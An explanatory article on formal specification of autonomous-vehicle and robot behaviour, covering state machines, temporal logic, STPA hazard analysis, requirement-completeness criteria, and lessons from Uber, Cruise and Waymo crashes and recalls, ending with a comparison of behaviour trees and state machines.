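# Specifying and verifying the high-level behaviour of safety-critical autonomous systems with state machines and other formal methods

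## High-level behaviour, state machines and temporal logic

The high-level behaviour of an autonomous system consists of its discrete decisions about modes and manoeuvres, such as whether a car changes lane, waits at a junction or pulls over. In a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure or kill people, a wrong decision at this level can do harm even when the steering and braking carry it out perfectly. Engineers therefore try to specify these decisions precisely enough to check them mathematically, as well as through test drives. The techniques for doing this are called formal methods, which *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes as mathematically defined ways of specifying how a system should behave and of reasoning about that specification. Two notations are commonly used for high-level behaviour: state machines, which describe what a system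 does from one moment to the next, and temporal logic, which expresses what it must always, never or eventually do.

### Where the decisions sit

The software of a self-driving car usually forms a chain. Perception and localisation use sensor readings to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. Planning turns that estimate into a path, and control turns the path into brake, throttle and steering commands. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, divide planning into three levels. A mission planner computes the route, a behaviour planner makes local decisions such as whether to proceed through an intersection, and a trajectory planner converts each decision into a trajectory. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls similar levels route, behaviour and trajectory planning, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*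 (2026) calls them path, behaviour and motion planning.

These components run concurrently and at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadrotor drone in which object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates about twice a second, the trajectory planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times a second. Each component uses the latest available output from the others, so any decision is based on estimates of slightly different ages.

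A vehicle's position, speed and heading vary continuously, but its manoeuvres are discrete. At a junction, for example, a car should either wait or cross, because stopping partway would leave it in the middle. Driving manuals also prescribe conduct situation by situation. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) gives the example of a stop line, where the behaviour planner commands the car to stop, observe the vehicles, bikes and pedestrians at the intersection, and go when its turn comes. Because the situations and the permitted behaviours both form finite sets, a state machine is a natural way to automate the choice. Most teams in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless vehicle competition run by the US defence research agency, combined state machines with rules of thumb in this way. However, *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration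 Scheme* (2020) describes state machines as useful for simple systems with few manoeuvres.

Some behaviour planners use probabilistic models instead of state machines, and end-to-end systems learn a direct mapping from sensor input to action, without a separate planner. Gammelli and colleagues argue that a robot must still perceive, decide and act to some degree. If that is right, engineers can still specify when a car may cross a junction, whatever software makes the decision, but it is harder to check that the software complies.

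### State machines

A finite state machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, and rules saying which input moves it from one state to another. A traffic light with two states, red and green, and one action that switches between them is about the smallest interesting case. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a slightly more general object, the transition system, which they write as

TS = (S, Act, →, I, AP, L).

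S is the set of states and Act the set of actions. The arrow stands for the transitions, each a triple of a state, an action and a next state, and I is the set of initial states. AP is a set of atomic propositions, basic statements that are either true or false, such as "the light is green". L labels each state with the propositions that hold in it. One action in one state can lead to several possible next states. Modellers use this to represent what the system does not control, such as what another driver will do.

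Plain states are clumsy when a system has to count or remember, so an extended state machine adds variables, guards (conditions that must hold before a transition can happen) and actions that a transition performs, such as changing a variable. For example, at a four-way junction where cars cross in order of arrival, a variable n, initially 0, can store the number of cars still ahead in the queue. If only the car at the front of each other road is counted, n never exceeds 3.

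| From | Input | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | car stops at the line; k cars arrived earlier | none | set n to k | Waiting |
| Waiting | an earlier arrival leaves | n > 0 | reduce n by 1 | Waiting |
| Waiting | any | n = 0 | none | Crossing |
| Crossing | car clears the junction | none | none | Approaching |

The machine stays in its current state on any other input. Without the variable, the designer would have to draw a separate waiting state for each queue length.

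A run is a sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows the transitions. The full state includes the value of n, so one run is (Approaching, 0), (Waiting, 2), (Waiting, 1), (Waiting, 0), (Crossing, 0). A state is reachable if some run arrives at it. Three modes and four values of n give twelve combinations, but only six are reachable: Approaching with n = 0, Waiting with any of the four values, and Crossing with n = 0. The other six include every case of crossing out of turn, so listing the reachable states is enough to prove that this machine never crosses out of turn. Model checking applies the same method to far larger models by automatically searching their reachable states for a violation.

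### Machines in parallel

Real systems consist of several machines running at once. Their parallel composition is a single machine whose states are combinations of the components' states. In Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' definition, components that share an action must take it together, while an action belonging to one component changes only that component's state. Their example is a pair of traffic lights, each with its own switching action. The composition has four states, including one in which both roads have a green light. Neither light's action depends on the other light, so if both start red, each can switch to green and allow a collision, even though each light is correct on its own.

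Composing state machines also multiplies their states. A lane-change machine with four states (Idle, Waiting, Changing, Finished) is easy to draw, but ten parallel machines of that size have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Variables have the same effect, since a single 32-bit integer has more than four billion values. This growth is known as state explosion. Some combinations will be unreachable, as at the junction, but finding out which ones takes work. Notations such as statecharts, which nest states inside states, make the diagram smaller but don't necessarily reduce the number of combinations.

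Behaviour planners gain states as engineers patch them to handle corner cases found in testing. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues observe that a naive planner may need fewer than five states, whereas a patched one may need at least three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each. Together these machines have over 8,000 combinations of states, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues judge such a planner almost impossible to analyse or debug by hand.

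They also describe a failure that checking each component separately would not have revealed. To merge into traffic near a concrete barrier, a trajectory planner produced a path with a sharp turn. A steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the hardware, so the car could not follow the turn closely and headed for the barrier. A safety system then braked, but slowing down tightened the steering limit further, and the car could get stuck in the intersection, stuttering. According to the analysis, the cause was an unlucky choice of parameters, not an inherent flaw in the software design. Testing can easily miss such a fault because it occurs only on a particular turn at a particular speed.

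### What a proof is about

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, separate from the program that does it. A property is a single claim about every run, such as "the car never crosses out of turn". The model is the mathematical object being checked, such as the table above, and the implementation is the code in the car. A proof shows that a model has a property. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress, this guarantee holds for the model and not for the actual system, so it extends to the car only as far as the code matches the model and the model matches the car's surroundings. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying these systems.

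Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification describes the right system. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who put the two questions as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The junction machine passes verification against the rule about taking turns, but it has no input for pedestrians, so a car that followed the table exactly would set off with someone on the crossing. Further verification against the same rule will never find this fault, because the rule does not mention pedestrians either. Finding it requires validation, in which somebody compares the specification with conditions on the street.

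### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Specifications need both kinds, since a car that never moves satisfies "never cross out of turn" but also never crosses.

A finite run can refute a safety property. Once the junction machine reaches Crossing with n = 1, the property has been violated, whatever happens next. Refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run, because after any finite run the good event might still happen. In the junction machine, "a waiting car eventually crosses" fails if some earlier arrival never leaves, because n then stays above zero forever. The designer can assume that other drivers eventually go or add behaviour for when they don't, but only the added behaviour helps a car facing a broken-down van.

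Temporal logic can state claims about a system's behaviour over time exactly. In 1977, Amir Pnueli introduced it as a language for specifying programs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues present a version called linear temporal logic. Its formulas combine atomic propositions using "not", "and", "or", "implies" and operators that refer to positions along an infinite run.

| Operator | Holds at a given step if | Driving sentence |
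|---|---|---|
| always p (□p) | p holds at that step and every later one | The car is always within the speed limit. |
| next p (○p) | p holds one step later | If the car is waiting and n = 0, it is crossing at the next step. |
| eventually p (◇p) | p holds at that step or some later one | The car eventually reaches its checkpoint. |
| p until q (p U q) | q holds at that step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that | The car stays behind the line until its turn comes. |

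"Until" is stricter in temporal logic than in English. The formula requires the turn to come, so a car that waits behind the line forever violates it. The operators also nest. The form □(p → ◇q) means that every p has a q at the same step or later, which suits requirements such as "whenever a sensor fails, the car eventually stops". It sets no deadline, so a stop three hours later would satisfy it. □◇p requires p to hold infinitely often, and ◇□p requires p to eventually become true and stay true. A linear-time formula is true or false of a single run, whereas branching-time logic can also describe the choices open at a state, for instance that from every state at least one possible future leads to a safe stop.

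### Why a driverless car needs its own fallback

The requirement to stop safely matters more when nobody in the car can take over. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs all the real-time driving while switched on, including manoeuvre planning.

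A Level 3 system still depends on a person to take over when it fails or is about to leave its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. It issues a request to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes the wheel or stops the car. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, because the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. After some failures, the car may only be able to stop in its current lane. A Level 5 system must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but its operational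 design domain is unlimited.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify guidance on the rules, states that features without a fallback user are not held to a lower standard. With or without such a user, a system that leaves its domain must aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules.

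When a driver is on board, the writer of a state machine can end the specification of every difficult case with a transition labelled "hand over". A driverless car instead needs states for pulling over and standing still, and a way into them from every other state. The junction machine has no such states. If a sensor fails while a driverless car is in Crossing, the car can either stop at once in the path of traffic or drive on with a failed sensor.

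## Deciding which situations the specification must cover

A designer who starts by drawing states can easily leave gaps like those in the junction machine. Before choosing a notation, the specifier therefore decides what belongs to the system and where it will operate, lists the harm it could do, derives the required behaviour from those hazards, and writes down what the system may assume and what it should do when an assumption fails. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, attributed most accidents involving computers to incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements rather than to coding errors.

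### The boundary and the operational design domain

The system boundary determines what the system can control and what it can only react to. If the system is the behaviour planner alone, its inputs include the list of detected vehicles and any message from the trajectory planner that no safe path exists. Passengers, police officers and remote staff who advise the car are also outside the boundary and can send the planner inputs. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) gives the example of an autopilot that may or may not control the throttle along with the aerodynamic surfaces. Somebody has to decide this, because the rest of the specification doesn't settle it. Later design choices can also add inputs. For example, if the engineers pick a processor that gives 30 milliseconds' warning before its power fails, the software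 needs a response to that warning.

The specification must cover conditions such as flooding even if the operational design domain excludes them, because water can rise in the middle of a trip. The car needs one rule that keeps it from setting out into excluded conditions and another for what to do if it meets them anyway. In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), over a fault in the second kind of rule. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. Detection worked in such a case, but the rule for what to do next was wrong. As an interim remedy, described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded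 Roadway* (2026), Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. These changes made the cars less likely to meet a flood, but a car that met one still needed a rule to stop.

### From hazards to requirements

One way to find the required behaviour is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method based on an accident model by Leveson. The analyst looks for contexts in which the controller causes harm by giving a command, withholding it, or giving it too early or too late, even though every component may be working correctly. Thomas applies the method to a train-door controller in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*.

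Thomas starts from three hazards: the doors close on a person, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas then draws the control loop, which shows the commands the controller can send, such as "open doors", and the information it receives. The controller's model of the situation has five variables. Train motion, emergency, alignment with the platform and obstruction of the doorway each have three possible values, including "unknown", and door position has four. That gives 3^4 × 4 = 324 combinations of values, or contexts, for every command. In each context the analyst asks whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. Many of the variables make no difference to the answer, so for "open doors" the contexts with known values reduce to five table rows.

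| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | Only if the doors are closing on someone |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only if the doors are closing on someone |

From these answers Thomas derives a formal requirement, which simplifies to

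open doors = stopped ∧ (aligned with platform ∨ emergency ∨ doors closing on a person).

The doors must open at platforms for the train to be useful to passengers, and the other two conditions are there for safety. Every case in the formula requires the train to have stopped, so the doors stay shut when the controller does not know whether the train is moving.

In the second row, opening the doors and keeping them shut are both hazardous. Thomas resolves the conflict with a design decision: the staff move passengers to other cars, the train stops, and then the doors open. In the fourth row, the train has stopped between platforms with its doors closing on someone. Opening the doors exposes passengers to the track, but leaving them shut traps a person, and the formula requires them to open. An engineer might prefer a different answer, but filling in the table requires someone to decide in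 advance which hazard takes priority.

### Assumptions and degraded modes

A requirement to open the doors only when the train has stopped is no better than the motion sensor. Jaffe and Leveson treat the conditions in such rules as assumptions about the environment, and they expect robust software to detect when an assumption is false and respond appropriately. For the junction machine, the list might begin like this:

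| Assumption | How it can fail | Response to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ahead in the queue eventually go | A van breaks down at its line | After a set time, treat the van as an obstacle and look for a safe way past |
| Perception counts every earlier arrival | A lorry hides a motorcycle | Edge forward for a better view before crossing |
| Other drivers stop at their lines | A driver ignores the stop sign | Brake or clear the junction, depending on position |
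| Position estimates are recent | Localisation freezes | Treat an old estimate as a missing one |

The list of situations needs to be reviewed whenever the system moves to a new place. Jaffe and Leveson recount how American air traffic control software, reused in Britain, folded its map of the country in two at the Greenwich meridian because its designers had not accounted for zero longitude. A robotaxi company that expands to another city runs a similar risk with local road signs and police practice.

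If a failure lasts, the car needs a degraded mode, in which it drives with reduced abilities, usually on its way to a minimal risk condition. The specification should give the trigger for each mode, the manoeuvres that remain available, the place to stop and the conditions for resuming. At the junction, the right response to a failed sensor depends on the state. In Approaching, the car can stop short of the line. In Waiting, it can stay where it is, although it then blocks the road behind. In Crossing, it should probably clear the junction slowly if the remaining sensors cover the way ahead, and otherwise stop there. If the sensor comes back after 20 seconds, the stored value of n is out of date, so the car should count the queue again before it moves.

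These transitions deserve more attention than their small share of driving time suggests. According to Leveson, most accidents happen during startup, shutdown, or a change from normal operation to another mode. Jaffe and Leveson also stress the return to normal conditions. In their example, software that warns an air traffic controller about a low-flying aircraft is probably incomplete unless it also reports when the aircraft has returned to a safe altitude.

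### A response to every input, to unexpected input and to silence

In the mid-1980s Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues drew up 26 formal criteria for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. Leveson lists three that make a state machine robust:

1. Every state has a transition for every possible input.
2. The conditions on the transitions out of a state cover all cases between them, so that joining them with "or" gives a statement that is always true.
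3. Every state has a response for when no input arrives within a given time.

If a rule applies when an input is greater than 5, these criteria also require a rule for values of 5 or less and another for when no value arrives. In the junction machine, the number of cars that arrived earlier, k, should be between 0 and 3, so the specifier has to decide what happens if perception reports 7. The Waiting state also has no timeout, so if perception stops sending reports, n never falls and the car waits forever, even if the junction is empty.

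The machine formally passes the first two tests because it stays in its current state on any input that its table does not list. This rule also covers inputs that nobody considered. For example, the car stays in Waiting if an ambulance comes up behind it or a police officer waves it through. Tools can search a finished state machine for unanswered inputs, but they would find none in this one. The criteria are more useful if the specifier writes out each response separately and gives a reason wherever the response is to do nothing.

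The list has since grown to more than 60 criteria. Many of the additions concern how people interact with the software, including mode confusion, where an operator misjudges which mode the automation is in. Others require that the controller use all its sensor inputs and that the specification set a maximum age for data. Engineers have turned the criteria into checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of a space station, among other projects. Leveson reports that industry found the criteria very useful for catching important flaws but difficult to apply as a checklist.

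### Why no check of the document is enough

Jaffe and Leveson call a specification internally complete if it answers a key set of questions that arise from information already in it. A specification is externally complete if it also contains all the core requirements of the application. These core requirements are independent, so nobody can deduce a missing one from the rest. For example, an engineer can't work out whether an autopilot should control the throttle from its other requirements.

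The test of covering all cases checks only the variables that the requirements mention, so as few as two requirements can pass it. "If the gap is clear, go" and "if the gap is not clear, wait" pass because they mention only the gap. Somebody must add pedestrians to the rules before the test requires responses for when a pedestrian is there, when none is there and when the sensors cannot tell. Hazard tables have the same limit, since their columns are the variables that the analyst thought of. Leveson remarks that the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself. Her practical standard is sufficient completeness, meaning that the specification distinguishes acceptable systems from unacceptable ones in the respects that designers and customers care about.

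Reviewers may also be worse at noticing omissions once they have a document in front of them. In experiments that Leveson cites, people who received an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who received no description, because they relied on it as if it were complete. In one experiment, which used diagrams of possible faults, even experts failed to use information that they could be expected to know but that the diagrams left out. This is a reason to have a second group list hazards before seeing the first group's list. Leveson noted in 2000 that nobody had experimentally tested the common belief that writing a formal specification reveals omissions.

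### Crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

When a self-driving car behaves dangerously, its specification may have lacked a rule for the situation or had the wrong one, or the car may have misperceived the situation despite having the right rule. The public record rarely shows whether the car's planner used a state machine, so crashes and recalls are evidence about what behaviour a specification should require, whatever its notation.

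The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved all three faults. An Uber test vehicle with an operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalking pedestrians. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never correctly predicted where she was going.

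The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to intervene in the meantime, but the operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The requirements had no rule for people crossing away from crosswalks, which contributed to the misperception. The delay was a wrong rule that would still have passed the three robustness criteria, because the software did have a response to an imminent collision.

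In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and explained in its report to NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and had therefore commanded the car to leave the traffic lane.

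The car misperceived the situation, but the rule was also partly at fault. Pulling over is a normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, and after a minor side impact it gets the car out of other drivers' way. After a collision with a person, the car should move only if it has established that nobody is underneath or in front of it. Cruise changed its software to keep the car stationary after certain collisions. The safest place to stop depends on what has just happened, so a specifier cannot define the minimal risk condition as a single manoeuvre.

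### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's school bus recall is a clear case of a wrong rule. Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past such a bus, near students getting off. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

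Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of its way. The feature responsible had been in the software before August without producing this behaviour, so the conflict between the two rules apparently already existed but had no effect until a change in prediction. An STPA table for the command "proceed" could have revealed the conflict. If one column records whether the bus's signals are on and another whether the car seems to be in the bus's way, the table has a row in which both are true, and somebody has to decide what the car should do.

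Waymo said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). The company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The assistant misperceived the situation, but the specification may also have lacked a rule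 for handling a wrong answer, which is possible with any input from outside the boundary. One possible rule is that the car remains stopped unless its own sensors also indicate that the signals are off, although a car that relied only on its sensors would gain little from asking.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one by a car that stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus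 Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a query does not establish that the update failed, but the January incident shows that correcting one wrong rule can leave other ways of breaking the same law.

### Work zones, closed lanes and hand signals

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering such zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise planned construction zones and drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said these cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise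 the construction zone, or both. The Phoenix cases were therefore failures of perception, but a wrong rule may have contributed to those in the Bay Area.

Waymo addressed both faults by improving recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards, according to the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a degraded mode for situations where the car is uncertain, and it can reduce the danger even when recognition is poor. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

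Closed lanes caused trouble again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred the cars from its freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

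The police manoeuvre was a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody passes while a crew clears debris or a crash ahead. Hogan was confused by the first one but stayed behind the police car. It is not clear from the public accounts whether Waymo had no rule for traffic breaks or the car failed to recognise one. A general rule against overtaking police vehicles that are blocking the road would cover traffic breaks without mentioning them, as long as the car recognised the police vehicles.

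Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances" and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. Waymo's description leaves it unclear whether the cars lacked a rule for closed lanes or failed to perceive the closure. That they may keep driving suggests they also lacked an effective rule for getting out of a closed lane.

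The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved off because it could no longer see the signal, the fault was a missing or wrong response to silence, which the third robustness criterion covers. A suitable rule would have the car follow the officer's last instruction until the officer gives another or the car has good evidence that the officer has left. Waymo finished installing its fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

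### Crash rates beside the recalls

A fleet can have these failures and still have a good overall safety record. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The recalls concern situations that make up a small part of those miles. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus behaviour in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so neither affects the count of injury crashes. Human drivers break the same rules. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the stopped bus.

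However, the average does not show specification writers which rule is missing. Unlike one driver's lapse, a fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet at once. Seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area construction lanes on a single day, and one software release spread the school bus conflict to thousands of vehicles.

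## Choosing a notation

After deciding how the system should respond in each situation, the specifier has to write the responses down. Several notations can express the same decisions, but they differ in how easily people can read and change the specification and in which tools can check it.

### One requirement written several ways

The four-state lane-change machine (Idle, Waiting, Changing, Finished) shows the differences. Its inputs are r, the side the car is asked to move to (None, Left or Right), and g, which is true when the gap in that lane is clear. It also stores i, the side the car is indicating, and d, the side it is steering to. When the car receives a request, it indicates and waits until the gap is clear, then steers across.

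Suppose the requirement is "abandon the lane change if the request is withdrawn". In a transition table this takes one row.

| From | Input | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | r = None | set i to None | Idle |

The English sentence does not specify what the car should do if the request disappears while the car is crossing the lane marking. The specifier is likely to notice the omission, because Changing is a separate state and needs its own row. Suppose the car should complete the change.

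A diagram of a flat state machine has the same content as a transition table, with an arrow in place of each row. In a statechart, nesting lets one arrow serve several states. If Waiting and Changing were both inside a state named Active, one arrow out of Active could handle a sensor failure in either. The arrow for a withdrawn request would still have to start at Waiting, because an arrow from Active would also interrupt a car halfway through a lane change.

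TLA+, a specification language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is built on set theory and logic. In it the step becomes a formula, with a prime marking a variable's value after the step:

state = Waiting ∧ r = None ∧ state′ = Idle ∧ i′ = None ∧ d′ = d

A TLA+ specification consists mainly of a condition on the starting state and a set of permitted steps joined by "or". Event-B, a related language, divides each step into a guard and an action. Its users usually start from an abstract model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model is consistent with the previous one.

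*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes set-based languages as well suited to complicated data but usually weak at expressing behaviour. It rates Event-B as better for dynamic behaviour than its predecessor, the B-Method. The lane-change machine has so little data that TLA+ or Event-B would add almost nothing. Either would help more with a protocol in which several cars each keep their own, possibly outdated, record of who arrived first at a junction.

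The specifier can also do without a machine and write only temporal-logic rules. The requirement then becomes

□((r = None ∧ d = None) → ○(i = None ∧ d = None)).

In words, whenever there is no request and the car is not yet steering across, at the next step it is neither indicating nor steering across. The rule does not refer to internal states, so it applies to any planner with these inputs and outputs.

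Rules are also compact when the order of events doesn't matter. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to visit five places near the windows of a building. Five "eventually" formulas joined by "and" are enough to specify this. A state machine that allowed every order would have to track 2^5, or 32, combinations of visited places.

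However, a car that never changes lane satisfies the withdrawal rule, so the list also needs a liveness rule that requires a lane change when there is a request and a clear gap. Somebody then has to check that the rules do not contradict each other.

### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree arranges tasks in a hierarchy and runs through it many times a second. Game developers invented the notation for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted it. The program sends a signal called a tick down from the root at a set frequency, and each node that receives it reports success, failure or, if it needs more time, running (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022, *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*).

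The leaves of the tree are actions, such as "indicate", and conditions, such as "is there a request?", which immediately report success or failure. The inner nodes determine which leaves receive the tick:

- A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if they all succeed.
- A fallback node, also called a selector, ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if they all fail.

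A first attempt at the lane change might look like this:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Is there a request?
    - Indicate
    - Wait for a clear gap
    - Steer across
  - Stay in lane with the indicator off

While the car waits for a gap, each tick passes through the request condition and the indicator and reaches "wait for a clear gap", which returns "running". If the request is withdrawn, the condition fails on the next tick, which makes the sequence fail. The fallback node then runs its second child, which switches the indicator off. The tree has no separate entry for withdrawal because the condition at the front of the sequence handles it.

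The same condition applies while the car is steering across. If the request disappears then, the tree halts the manoeuvre and commands the car to stay in its lane while it is straddling two. If the gap reading changes halfway instead, "wait for a clear gap" returns running again, so the tree stops steering and leaves the car between lanes with its indicator on. To prevent both faults, the designer can add another sequence at the front, with "is d Left or Right?" followed by "finish steering across". In the state machine, the Changing state already records that the manoeuvre has begun. The tree starts again from the root on every tick, so it needs a stored variable or a sensor reading to recover that fact.

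### What trees gain and lose

The main advantage of behaviour trees is modularity. Every subtree returns one of the same three results, so a designer can move, replace or test one without rewiring the others. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) likens running a subtree to a function call, which returns control to the caller, and a state machine's transition to a "go to" statement, which transfers control without returning it. For example, if a robot must recharge whenever its battery runs low, a tree can handle this with one subtree placed ahead of the normal task, whereas a flat state machine needs a transition to the charging state from every state in which the battery might run low.

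The order of the children in a behaviour tree matters. Iovino and colleagues describe a tree for a robot that must carry a cube to a delivery point. If the tree checks whether the robot is at the delivery point before checking whether it is holding the cube, the robot drives to the delivery point, leaves to fetch the cube, detects that it is no longer at the delivery point and turns back, repeating this indefinitely. They also cite a proof that state machines are more expressive than behaviour trees, because their actions can depend on internal variables and past decisions.

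Some designers combine the two notations. A top-level state machine switches between modes, which keeps the current mode visible to human users, and a behaviour tree inside each mode organises the tasks. For a driverless car, "normal driving", "pulling over" and "stopped" would be modes in the state machine, where a safety assessor can find them.

### Comparisons of trees and state machines in robotics

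Iovino and colleagues controlled a robot with both notations in a fetch-and-place task, in simulation and on real hardware. With the same underlying skills, the robot behaved the same way under either notation, but the notations differed in how much work it took to change the design. Adding or removing a behaviour took a fixed number of operations in a tree, while in a fault-tolerant state machine the number grew with the size of the machine.

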